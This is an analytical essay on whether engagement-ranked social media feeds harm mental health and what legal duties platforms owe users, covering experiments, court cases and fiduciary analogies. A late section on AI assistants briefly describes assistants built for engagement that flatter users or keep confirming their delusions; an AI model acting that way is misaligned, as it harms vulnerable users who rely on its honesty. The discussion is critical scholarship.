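In November 2025 lawyers for American school districts revealed that in Meta's own research, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The lawyers accused the company of burying the research. In *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, Meta replies that the research did not involve teenagers or Instagram, and that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them only thought they felt better without it. The second objection applies to every experiment of this kind, because participants know they have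 stopped using Facebook.

In a smaller trial, the Canadian psychologist Gary Goldfield and his colleagues recruited 220 students aged 17 to 25 who already had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Half of them cut their social media use to about an hour a day for three weeks. This group came to feel better about their weight and appearance, while the others did not. Goldfield later became an expert witness for young people suing the platforms in Los Angeles.

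Someone who leaves a platform gives up everything on it, so these results cannot show how much of the harm comes from ranking. Facebook's early history suggests that some of it has other causes. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges as Facebook reached them one after another from 2004, mostly before it had a news feed. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, and the researchers think the most likely reason is that students compared themselves with their peers. Such comparisons could still harm users if a platform stopped ranking for engagement.

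### Experiments that change only the feed

The most direct test of ranking keeps people on the same platform and changes the order of the posts. The Facebook experiment on users' moods that Balkin criticised was a test of this kind. For a week in 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The change was real but very small, and the words people post don't reliably show how they feel.

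In later experiments, researchers asked people how they felt. As reported earlier, X's algorithmic feed had no significant effect on well-being over seven weeks, but engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a ten-day experiment in which they moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people. People who saw fewer of these posts felt less angry and sad.

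Ranking can alter people's moods, but no experiment has shown that it makes anyone clinically ill. The experiments so far were badly suited to finding out, because they recruited ordinary adults, mostly to study politics. A better experiment would recruit people with a history of eating disorders and give a random half of them a feed that limits how many dieting videos appear in a row. Limiting those videos would be easier to justify ethically than adding harmful posts, and a platform could do it without building anything very new.

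### How a small average can hide a large effect

Suppose a company changes the ranking for 1 million users and measures depression with a questionnaire (all numbers here are invented). Higher scores mean worse depression, and the standard deviation of the scores is 10 points.

| Users | Number | Change in each person's score | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 880,000 | 0 | 0 |
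| Slightly helped | 100,000 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Badly harmed | 20,000 | +10 | +0.2 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | | +0.1 |

The average effect is 0.1 points, or 0.01 standard deviations, which most researchers would call negligible. Yet 20,000 people have become much more depressed. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would miss this, because chance typically makes two groups of that size differ by almost half a point. If the researchers could recruit 100 people from the third row and split them into two groups, chance would typically produce a difference of about 2 points, and a 10-point difference would be hard to miss, but it is difficult to know in advance whom to recruit.

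The same average would result if everyone's score rose by 0.1 points, which would hardly matter. A small average is therefore consistent with serious harm to a few people but is not evidence of it. There is some direct evidence that people respond differently. When Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week, 46% tended to feel better after browsing social media, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. However, the study was small and measured mood, not illness.

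### The sceptics' case

Sceptics' first objection is reverse causation. A depressed teenager may stay in bed with her phone because she is depressed, so a survey would find more depression among heavy users even if phone use doesn't cause it. Nagata's cohort and the experiments in which people left a platform answer this objection best, because in both the change in use came first. The effects in these stricter studies are much smaller than the gaps in simple surveys, which suggests that reverse causation explains a good part of the association.

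Meta also points to other causes, including school pressure, in-person bullying and the pandemic. It cites a 2023 study in which time on social media had little influence on mental health compared with bullying and lack of family support. And it notes that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from about 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or grew.

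The decline counts against any claim that social media alone drives the national trend. But it starts from a pandemic year, and depression rates can rise or fall for other reasons. The 2023 study measured hours, so it could not distinguish between people who spent the same amount of time on very different feeds.

The sceptics' most authoritative source is a December 2023 report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. Their committee concluded that the research "did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescent health" at the level of the population. It found both harms and benefits, and mostly weak associations. Because this conclusion is about teenagers as a whole, it is compatible with the 20,000 people in the table. Nagata's study and the results of the large deactivation experiment came later. They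 strengthen the case for a small average harm but do not overturn the committee's view that evidence for a large one is lacking.

### General and specific causation

A court has to sort this evidence by whether it bears on general causation (whether something can cause a kind of harm) or specific causation (whether it caused this person's harm). In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl explains that an expert on general causation need only address whether a platform's design can cause the harm in the population or some part of it. Another expert, who knows the claimant's history, addresses other possible causes of her illness.

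The companies had asked Kuhl to exclude 11 experts on general causation. She relied on a 2024 case about a railway worker who was exposed to diesel exhaust and died of lymphoma. The appeal court in that case let experts testify that the exhaust caused his cancer, even though no published study had reached that conclusion. It reasoned that studies reveal associations and experts have to judge what explains them. Experts often do this with a method named after the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in which they weigh nine features of the evidence, such as whether the exposure came first, whether more exposure brings more harm and whether experiments support the link. Judges still exclude careless reasoning. In 2023 a California court rejected an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on one study and ignored contrary studies.

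Kuhl was deciding whether jurors could hear the experts, not whether the experts were right. One of her arguments is weak. She reasoned that studies which found harm regardless of what teenagers were viewing tend to suggest that design features caused it rather than content. But a study that never records what teenagers viewed cannot rule out content as the cause. If one video in ten were harmful and the rest innocuous, a survey that measured only hours of use would still find that heavy users were worse off.

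In March 2026 the judge in the federal cases also excluded three opinions by two experts for the companies, before a planned trial over a Kentucky school district's claim (Daily Journal, *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial*, 2026).

Statistics can help establish specific causation, but they are often not enough. Suppose 10 in 100 teenagers become depressed without a certain kind of feed and 13 in 100 with it. The feed can cause depression, but 10 of the 13 would have become depressed anyway, so there is only a 23% chance that it caused any one teenager's depression. The feed is more likely than not to be the cause only if it more than doubles the risk, which is why some American courts look for a doubling. A claimant whose risk rose by less needs evidence about herself, such as a record of what she watched and when her symptoms changed.

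The outcome of a case can also depend on how the legal test is worded. In February 2026 Meta said the question for the jury in K.G.M.'s case was whether Instagram was a substantial factor in her struggles. By March it was saying the question was whether those struggles "would have existed without Instagram". Someone whose mild illness became severe because of a feed might win under the first test but lose under the second.

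### The New Mexico estimate of 1 in 10

The boldest estimate a court has accepted comes from New Mexico's case against Meta. Zachary Ward, who teaches health decision sciences at Harvard, calculated that 1 in 10 of the state's residents aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern they would not have without social media. He attributed to social media 26% of cases of depressive symptoms, 20% of anxiety symptoms and 40% of disordered eating among middle-school pupils. The figure for girls' disordered eating was 45%, according to KANW's *New Mexico Department of Justice rests case in second phase* (2026).

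Ward used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils, adjusted for the other influences it recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. Estimates of this kind compare the actual rate of a problem with the rate expected if nobody were exposed:

share of cases due to exposure = 1 − (expected rate without exposure ÷ actual rate)

The result is reliable only if the expected rate is accurate. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 teenagers were depressed before they ever used social media, and social media has no effect on anyone. Depressed teenagers are more drawn to it, so 70% of them become heavy users, compared with 40% of the rest.

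| | Depressed | Not depressed | Rate of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 210 | 280 | 43% |
| Light users | 90 | 420 | 18% |
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A researcher who used light users' depression rate as the rate without exposure would calculate that social media caused 41% of the depression, even though it caused none. Adjusting for family problems or bullying would help if those explained the difference. But pupils answer the New Mexico survey only once, so it cannot show whether their depression came before their heavy social media use, and Ward had to rely on other research for that.

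Two rough checks suggest that Ward's figures are high. The judgment reports that high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. If half the students were in the heavier group, lowering their rate to that of the others would remove about 15% of cases, not the 26% Ward estimates. He presumably used a wider comparison, such as one with teenagers who use no social media, but those teenagers are unusual in many other ways.

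The deactivation experiments provide the other check. If 20% of people have symptoms above some threshold and everyone improves by 0.05 standard deviations, about 7% of those cases disappear. Removing 26% would take an improvement four times as large. But the experiments covered adults who gave up one platform for six weeks, and years of exposure to several platforms might well do more harm to a 13-year-old. If the harm is concentrated among people close to the threshold, ending it would also remove more cases than the average effect suggests. The experiments therefore do not refute Ward, but they set a high standard of proof for a survey of this type.

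The category is also broad. Ward's figures imply that 21% of the children with a concern make up 1 in 10 of all children, so nearly half of New Mexico's young people would have at least one concern. Most of them would not have a diagnosis.

Meta's experts disputed the estimate in court. Justin McCrary, an economist and law professor, argued that Ward's findings were correlations and did not show causes (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026, *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*). A statistician faulted the state's main witness on the subject for not considering wider access to mental health care (Salvatore, 2026, *Social Media Not Proven To Harm Mental Health, Judge Told*). Wider access can increase diagnoses without any change in how people feel, but it less obviously explains what pupils report in a survey.

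The judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and thought Meta's experts had defined evidence too narrowly. He preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from a child psychiatrist whose clinic found that social media played a significant role in about 30% of its patients' conditions. That is a reasonable way to decide whether some harm exists, but it is less convincing as support for a precise fraction, because a psychiatrist sees only the children who become ill.

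The ruling did not depend on the fraction. The judge wrote that even without such percentages it was highly probable that Meta's practices, including displaying counts of likes and encouraging use at all hours, would increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss. Ward measured exposure to all social media, so his estimate does not isolate the harm from Meta, let alone from its ranking. An individual would not win a case on the estimate alone, since on Ward's figures 79% of the affected children would have had a concern anyway.

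### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. Her family had not known how ill she was. In the last six months of her life she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, 2,100 of them about depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, had emailed her suggestions for more images about depression.

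An inquest establishes how someone died but does not decide whether anyone is legally liable. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the material had probably "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". This is a weaker finding than that she would have lived if she had not seen the material, which he did not claim to know.

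The coroner at Molly Russell's inquest could examine the posts she had seen, in order and with dates, alongside testimony about how she had changed. Population studies lack this evidence. A child psychiatrist told the court that some of the material had disturbed his sleep for weeks. Elizabeth Lagone, a Meta executive, defended many of the Instagram posts as people expressing their feelings, and apologised for some that had broken the company's rules.

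Walker also wrote that the platforms' algorithms had led to binges of images, videos and text, "some of which were selected and provided without Molly requesting them". This finding makes the case stronger evidence about recommendation than a record of searches would be. But it does not show how much of what she saw came from the feed and how much she looked for, or whether a chronological feed of the accounts she followed would have been safer. His conclusion also rests largely on what the posts contained, which the jurors in K.G.M.'s case had to disregard.

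## How the relationship between a feed and its user differs from an advisory one

Platforms sent Molly Russell some posts she had not asked for, whereas people normally see a doctor or a lawyer because they want advice. Supporters of a duty of loyalty, such as Balkin, compare platforms with these professions, so their case depends partly on how closely a feed resembles an adviser.

### What doctors, lawyers, advisers and brokers owe

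A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before treating her. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck during birth. They did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. They must also disclose any risk they know, or ought to know, that the particular patient would think significant, so they have to learn something about her first.

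Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer's client sets the objectives and decides whether to settle. Someone else may pay the lawyer, as an employer or insurer often does, but only if the client gives informed consent and the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment.

American financial law is a particularly useful comparison because it has different standards for two kinds of recommender. An investment adviser gives continuing advice, often for a yearly fee, and is a fiduciary. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, sets out the principles of this duty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the adviser must make a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives and reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's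 best interest. The adviser must also monitor the client's investments throughout the relationship, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site.

A broker arranges trades and often earns a commission on each one. Until 2020, a broker's recommendation to an ordinary customer only had to be suitable, meaning the broker had reasonable grounds to think it fitted the customer's finances and aims. If two funds were suitable, the broker could recommend the one that paid the higher commission.

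The SEC then introduced a stricter rule, *Regulation best interest* (eCFR). A broker who makes a recommendation must act in the customer's best interest and may not put the firm's interests first. The broker must understand the recommendation's risks and costs, and reasonably believe that it suits the customer's age, finances, experience and tolerance for risk. Firms must also eliminate sales contests and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period. A firm cannot meet the standard merely by disclosing its conflicts of interest, according to *Reg BI and Form CRS*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator.

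The broker's duty is still narrower than the adviser's. It applies only to recommendations, and brokers have no duty to monitor accounts, as SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a trade group's summary, points out. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020) confirm that the rule does not cover trades a customer makes without a recommendation from the firm.

The part of the broker rule that covers a series of trades fits a feed well. It requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that the trades are not excessive "when taken together", even if each one is in the customer's interest. Suppose a broker recommends 200 trades a year to a customer with $50,000, and each trade costs $60 (the numbers are invented). Each trade may look sensible, but together they cost $12,000, so the investments must earn 24% that year before the customer makes any money.

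Feeds can do cumulative harm too. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue in *Affective AI Safety* (2026) that no single recommendation harms a teenager whose feed fills with posts about self-harm, so checking posts one by one will miss the problem. Under an equivalent of the broker rule, a platform would have to consider the last 200 videos it had shown the woman recovering from an eating disorder, as well as the next one.

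### Comparing the relationships feature by feature

| | Doctor | Lawyer | Investment adviser | Broker | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person ask for advice? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No, she only opens the app |
| Who pays? | Patient, insurer or state | Usually the client | Client, often by a yearly fee | Customer, often by commission | Mostly advertisers |
| Is there an agreed goal? | Better health | The client's objectives | The client's objectives | The customer's investment aims | No |
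| What is known about her? | What she reports and what tests show | What she reveals in confidence | Her finances and plans | Her investment profile | What she watches, and for how long |
| How far does she rely on the judgment? | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily | It varies | To choose posts, but not to decide what is good for her |
| Does she consent each time? | Yes, to each treatment | To major decisions | Often gives general authority | Usually, to each trade | No |
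| Must anyone ask about her circumstances? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and keep watch afterwards | Yes, when recommending | Generally not |

The most important difference, for anyone who wants platforms to be full fiduciaries, is that a user and a platform have no agreed goal. If a client tells an adviser that she wants to retire at 60, a court can judge the advice against that aim. A user may open an app to see a friend's photos, to relax or to put off going to bed, but she doesn't tell the company which. Without a goal, a court would find it hard to decide whether a pottery lesson served her better than a comedy sketch. It could still enforce a duty not to make an eating disorder worse, because almost no user wants that.

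Users also rely on a feed less than clients rely on an adviser, and in a different way. One piece of bad financial advice can cost a client her savings, while a user can scroll past a bad video in a second. But the user cannot see the other 1,700 or so posts that the system considered, so she depends on it to select the posts she can choose from.

Users do not ask a feed for advice, but this difference matters less than it first appears. Brokers owe their duty whenever they make a recommendation, even an unsolicited one. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, regulators generally look at whether a message is a "call to action" that would reasonably influence someone to trade. InvestmentNews' *Regulators* (2021) reported a warning from Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, that nudges from trading apps could count as recommendations, and were more likely to if they were closely tailored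 to the individual. In a later speech, Lee (2021) added that customers' age and inexperience could also be relevant. The financial rules cover only investments, but by the same reasoning, a platform whose feed tailors every item to one person can hardly escape a duty by arguing that nobody asked it for advice.

Other differences strengthen the case for a duty. Lawyers paid by someone other than the client must follow extra rules that protect the client, because they may be tempted to please the payer. Advertisers pay for most feeds, but users have no comparable protection. A patient can refuse a treatment before it starts, whereas autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Because users don't consent to each video in advance, and requiring them to would be absurd, the company has more reason to be careful about what it plays next.

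The company also learns a lot about its users without talking to them. A patient knows what she has told her doctor and can correct a misunderstanding. The woman in the example doesn't know that the system has recorded how long she lingers on diet videos, so she can't explain why she does it. A nutrition student might watch the same videos to the end without risk. A doctor could tell the two apart by asking a question or two, but a system that only observes behaviour may treat them alike. The company can therefore exploit a weakness that it doesn't always have enough information to recognise, which is a good reason to require it to ask users questions.

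### Bookmakers and customers who cannot stop

In some respects, a company that runs a feed is more like a gambling company than an adviser. Gambling companies do not usually advise their customers, and they profit when someone who wants to stop keeps gambling.

Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, was winning about £50,000 a year from betting until 2005. On 5 June 2006 he asked the bookmaker William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. An employee agreed but did not apply the ban, and Calvert went on to lose about £2 million, including £347,000 bet on the American team to win golf's Ryder Cup.

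According to WLR Daily's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), the High Court held that William Hill was not liable to Calvert merely because it knew he was a problem gambler. The company had also not taken responsibility for all its problem gamblers by adopting a policy on exclusion. It owed Calvert a duty because he had asked for help and its employee had agreed to give it. Olswang's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, a law firm's account, explains that his request also answered the objection that stopping him would interfere with his autonomy.

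William Hill had breached its duty, but Calvert lost because the judge found that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway, though more slowly. The Court of Appeal agreed, holding that the duty was to stop him betting by telephone with William Hill, not to stop him gambling altogether (WLR Daily).

A user who sets a time limit, or asks an app to stop showing her diet videos, makes a similar request. If the company accepts it and then carelessly ignores it, *Calvert* supports a duty of care towards her, even if she is an adult. The company could argue that she would have gone to another app, but this argument is weaker for a feed than for a bookmaker. Any bookmaker can take the same bet, while a rival app would start with little data on what keeps her watching, though it would probably collect that data quickly.

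English courts have since considered a customer who never asked for help. Lee Gibson, a landlord, lost more than £1.4 million on Betfair's betting exchange over ten years. Betfair gave him a personal manager who received regular reports on the biggest losers among his customers. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that Gibson was a problem gambler. Gibson had hidden the problem, told the company he was comfortable with his spending, and shown it evidence that he could afford his losses. According to CMS's *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair*, the trial judge thought that the personal manager and the incentives to gamble did not create a duty without such knowledge.

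The trial judge also found that identifying a problem gambler from data alone would have been very difficult between 2009 and 2019. The appeal judges did not decide whether data analysis could do so today, or whether Betfair would have owed Gibson a duty if it had known he was a problem gambler. A platform would therefore be unwise to treat the case as settling what it ought to know. Gibson could mislead Betfair about his finances, but the company that runs an app can directly observe a user who keeps closing and reopening it at 1 a.m.

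### Whether a compulsive customer's consent counts

In another English case, a problem gambler known as RTM received targeted marketing from Sky Betting and Gaming. In January 2025 the High Court held that he had not validly consented to the marketing or to the use of his data, because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely.

The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) reversed that decision. Under data protection law, the company must prove that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The court held that these are all objective questions, so a judge does not consider the customer's state of mind or whether he was vulnerable. UK Human Rights Blog's *Cookies* (2026) points out that the company and the data protection regulator had both accepted that vulnerability might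 matter if the company knew or should have known about it, but the court rejected that as well.

This is very different from *Montgomery*, where the doctor had to consider what one particular patient would want to know. The difference is partly practical, since a doctor talks to each patient, while a website cannot examine the state of mind of everyone who ticks a box. But without that examination, a box ticked once is poor evidence that a compulsive user accepts what the company does with her data every night. The case is not over. According to the UK Supreme Court's page for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), the justices gave RTM permission to appeal on some issues on 28 September.

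### Kakavas and the predatory state of mind

Between June 2005 and August 2006, Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's casino in Melbourne. He had been diagnosed with pathological gambling, and complained that Crown had tempted him with rebates on his losses and flights on its corporate jet. By the time his case reached Australia's highest court, he mainly argued that Crown had exploited his inability to make sensible decisions at the gaming table.

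In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), Kakavas relied on the doctrine of unconscionable conduct, which lets a court undo a bargain if one side has taken unfair advantage of the other's special weakness. The High Court of Australia unanimously rejected his claim. He had to show that Crown knew about his disability or had deliberately avoided finding out about it. It was not enough that a reasonable casino would have made inquiries, or that Crown was indifferent to his interests, because the doctrine requires "a predatory state of mind". Kakavas had presented himself as a confident, wealthy businessman, and the judges doubted that an inquiry into his mental state would have achieved much, since it depended on his cooperation.

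Robinson, in *The Conscience of the King*, criticises the Kakavas decision for limiting relief for people who suffer unconscionable treatment. The decision sets a high standard, but some of the court's reasoning does not apply to feeds. The judges stressed that casinos and gamblers openly try to take each other's money, whereas platforms present a feed as a selection made for the user. They also noted that Kakavas kept deciding to go to the casino when he was not overcome by the urge to gamble. A phone user can delete an app in a similar moment, but if she doesn't, the app is already within reach when the urge returns.

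The judges also accepted that a casino might victimise a gambler who was evidently drunk, adolescent or senile. Under this reasoning, a platform that knows a user is 13 is in a weaker legal position than Crown was.

The company with the 200,000 late-night viewers might also fail the *Kakavas* test, because it knew about their difficulty and set out to profit from it. Its lawyers would reply that it knew only of a pattern in the data, not of any individual's disability. This defence is weak, because the company used the pattern to select the individuals. If it had applied the same weight to everyone without studying the effects, it would probably have been merely indifferent, and the users would have had no claim under this doctrine.

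### Bars that serve drunk customers

American courts once held that a bar was not responsible for what its drunk customers did, because they considered the drinking, rather than the sale, to be the cause of the harm. Most states have since changed this rule by statute or court decision. Texas, for example, makes a bar liable for serving an adult who was so obviously drunk that he was a clear danger to himself and others, if his drunkenness then caused the injury. The bartender has to notice the customer's visible condition but does not need to know his history.

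If a bar's customer gets drunk and injures someone else, such as a pedestrian he runs over, many states let the victim sue the bar. They don't let the customer sue over his own injuries, because he chose to drink. This makes alcohol law an awkward model for feeds, since the people feeds harm are mostly their own users.

Florida's law is more relevant to compulsive use. Its statute generally protects bars from liability for serving adults, but not if a bar knowingly serves someone habitually addicted to alcohol. In *Ellis v. N.G.N. of Tampa* (1991), the state's supreme court held that a customer can prove this knowledge with circumstantial evidence, such as the bar having served him many drinks on many occasions. Serving him many drinks on one night is not enough. A platform records every visit, so it has a history of each user's habits that a bartender may not remember.

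| | What the business must know | How the late-night viewers would fare |
|---|---|---|
| *Calvert* | That the customer asked it to stop him and it agreed | Only those who had asked for a limit would be owed a duty |
| *Kakavas* | That the customer could not judge his own interests, unless it deliberately avoided finding out | They might succeed, because the company singled them out |
| Texas alcohol law | That the customer was obviously and dangerously drunk | They would probably fail, because no single visit looks dangerous |
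| Florida alcohol law | That the customer was habitually addicted | The company's records could help to prove its knowledge |

### Whether a company must go looking for vulnerable users

Professionals must ask about a client's circumstances, but none of these gambling and alcohol rules gives customers a general right to have a business investigate whether they are vulnerable. British gambling licences do require companies to have procedures for dealing with customers whose behaviour may indicate a problem. But the Court of Appeal explained in Gibson's case that breaking the regulator's code does not by itself make a company liable to the customer.

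Liability that depends only on what a company knows gives the company an incentive not to study its users, as would a loyalty law that required proof of intent. A duty to inquire would remove that incentive, but the company would have to watch its users more closely, including many who are well and would resent it. The company can begin by measuring how a ranking change affects a large group, then decide whether it needs to know more about any one person.

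### Assistants that advise and want the user back

A conversational AI assistant resembles an adviser in several ways that a feed does not. The user asks it questions, describes her circumstances and may act on its answers. If its developer also earns more when she keeps returning, the developer has a reason to make it agreeable even when she needs it to disagree.

The philosopher Benjamin Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that developers of AI assistants can owe users fiduciary duties. A fiduciary must have control over another person's interests and have undertaken to act for that person, who reasonably relies on this. Control alone is not enough, since employers have it over their staff without thereby becoming fiduciaries. Lange thinks a developer can make such an undertaking by designing an assistant that expresses concern for the user and invites her to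 confide in it. The undertaking is stronger when people use the assistant for support or sensitive advice, disclose a lot and return over a long period. Lange would extend these duties to the developer of a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and given personal information.

Lange explicitly does not extend the argument to digital platforms generally. That is sensible, because a feed that plays a diet video has not told the user that it understands her or wants her to recover.

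One of the duties Lange derives is an "obligation to know". Some harms build up over weeks, as when an assistant keeps confirming a user's delusions. A single conversation may not reveal the pattern, but the developer can look for it across many users. According to Lange, a developer that could detect such a pattern and does not has breached its duty of care, even if it could not have prevented the harm. A developer may choose a system that limits what it knows in order to protect privacy, but not in order to avoid finding out about harm. If it claims that monitoring would be too expensive, independent reviewers should be able to examine its data and costs and publish what they find.

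This argument is persuasive for an assistant that encourages people to confide in it. A therapist who made notes on every session but refused to read them would be failing her patients. But a regulator would probably have to enforce most of this duty, since an uninjured user could not sue in negligence. Lange acknowledges that monitoring also gives a developer more power over a user, because it can detect her distress. Someone who tells an assistant about her eating disorder may not want its developer to analyse what she said.

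It is less clear what the developer may do with its findings. Lange also argues that it should not redesign an assistant around its own view of what is good for users without their authorisation. If a developer finds that some users are becoming dependent and makes the assistant less affectionate towards everyone, it acts on a pattern of harm, but many users who were not dependent lose something they valued. Lange would require a documented justification and, where possible, settings that leave the choice to users. Such settings work for people who can judge their own situation, but a person whose judgment the assistant has distorted may choose to keep the version that is harming her.

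A developer's conflict of interest may be harder to manage than an investment adviser's. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change how it pays the adviser. When a developer trains an assistant to keep users coming back, the commercial aim shapes the answers themselves. Lange argues that developers should eliminate such a conflict if they can, and otherwise keep it from influencing the assistant, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If they can do neither, they should stop the conflicted activity.

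Feeds and assistants are also starting to share information. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. If a user confides in an assistant and the same company uses what she said to choose her next video, the company can no longer argue that she never told it anything or relied on it for advice. This makes the case for treating the company as an adviser much stronger, at least in how it uses what she said.

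## Who should pay, and whether a court can order a feed to change

A company that breaks a duty to a user is rarely the only cause of her illness. Strangers made the videos she watched, other apps recommended them too, her parents may have bought the phone, and she may already have been ill. Courts have long experience of deciding who pays when harm has several causes, but much less of ordering a company to change its feed, which New Mexico asked a judge to do in 2026.

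### Dividing the cost of one illness

Before deciding how much a company should pay, a court has to decide whether the company's conduct was a cause of the illness. The simplest test is whether the person would have become ill without that conduct. This test fails if two apps each showed a girl enough dieting videos to make her ill. Either feed alone would have done the same harm, so neither company's conduct would count as a cause. The substantial-factor test, which the jurors in K.G.M.'s case applied, avoids that result. New Mexico's standard jury instruction also accepts that a harm can have several causes, as long as each is "reasonably connected as a significant link" to it.

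Jurors can then divide the fault. Suppose a 15-year-old's eating disorder costs $120,000 to treat, and a jury values her suffering at $80,000. The jury assigns 40% of the fault to one video app, 20% to another, 25% to the people who posted the videos and 15% to her parents (all numbers here are invented). She cannot trace the posters and will not sue her parents, so the amount she receives depends on the state's rule:

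| Rule | What she can collect from the two companies |
|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $120,000 |
| The companies owe all the treatment costs but only their shares of the suffering (California's rule) | $168,000 |
| Either company owes the whole loss | $200,000 |

The first rule protects a company from paying for other people's faults, but the girl bears the cost of every wrongdoer she cannot find. That could be a large part of the total on social media, where hundreds of strangers may have posted the videos, and none of them knew what else she was watching. The last rule protects her fully, but a company with 5% of the fault might have to pay for everything because it is the only one with money. California's compromise at least ensures that someone pays for her treatment.

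Under the eggshell rule, a negligent defendant is liable for the full harm it causes, even if the victim's existing illness made that harm worse. Suppose a month of diet videos would merely bore most viewers but puts a woman with an eating disorder in hospital. A company that was negligent towards her owes the cost of the hospital stay, but not the cost of treatment she would have needed anyway. Vulnerable users still have to prove that the feed made them worse.

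### The penalties in New Mexico v. Meta

A state that sues over harm to its whole population can avoid dividing up each person's losses. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in two phases. In the first, which ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026, jurors decided whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks of its platforms.

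The law sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, so the total depended on what counted as a violation. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, jurors had to count the people under 18 in the state who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if Meta had informed them properly. The jurors counted 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty, for a total of $375 million. Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. The jury's count equals nearly 40% of that number, although it could also include Facebook users and teenagers from other years.

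If the jury had been told to count misleading statements instead, and had found 50, the maximum penalty would have been $250,000. Counting people makes the penalty grow with the number of users a company misleads, which suits a platform with a huge audience. But Meta owed the same $5,000 for a teenager who came to no harm as for one who became seriously ill. And because the penalty was for misleading users, a company could avoid a second one by describing its feed honestly without changing the ranking.

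### Public nuisance and the polluting factory

In the second phase, in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. New Mexico courts have applied this doctrine to a smoky junkyard, a rowdy dance hall and a horse corral that attracted flies. The state has to show interference with a public right, not just many private injuries. Pollution that stops a hundred landowners from using a stream is not a public nuisance for that reason alone, but it is one if it kills the fish that everyone has a right to catch.

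Meta argued that its platforms are private services and that any injuries are individual. Biedscheid answered that the harm had spread to public institutions. Teachers had described constant disruption in class, and a psychiatrist testified that children in crisis slept in emergency-room hallways while waiting for a bed. The nuisance did not have to involve land. In 1940 the state's highest court had treated an unqualified man's practice of medicine as a public nuisance because it endangered a whole community.

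Meta also pointed to other causes. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid relied on a California case about lead paint, in which an appeal court held that a company can be liable for a nuisance even if others helped create it. He thought Instagram caused schools more trouble than its rivals did because it centres on relationships between people. He applied the eggshell rule to the whole state, reasoning that Meta was responsible for the results of its conduct even if poverty, abuse and violence had already made New Mexico's teenagers more fragile. This reasoning answers an objection about how severe the harm was, but it does not help show how much of the harm Meta caused. For that, the state relied partly on its disputed estimate that social media had harmed one child in ten.

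Biedscheid accepted that parents have a part in keeping children safe, but this did not relieve Meta of responsibility either. He found that Meta had made the parents' part harder by failing to give them clear information. He also rejected Meta's argument that a shortage of police was an independent cause of sexual exploitation on its platforms.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance should extend. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it. That objection is serious for pills and paint but much weaker for a feed, because the company controls what the feed does every time someone opens it and can change it for everybody overnight.

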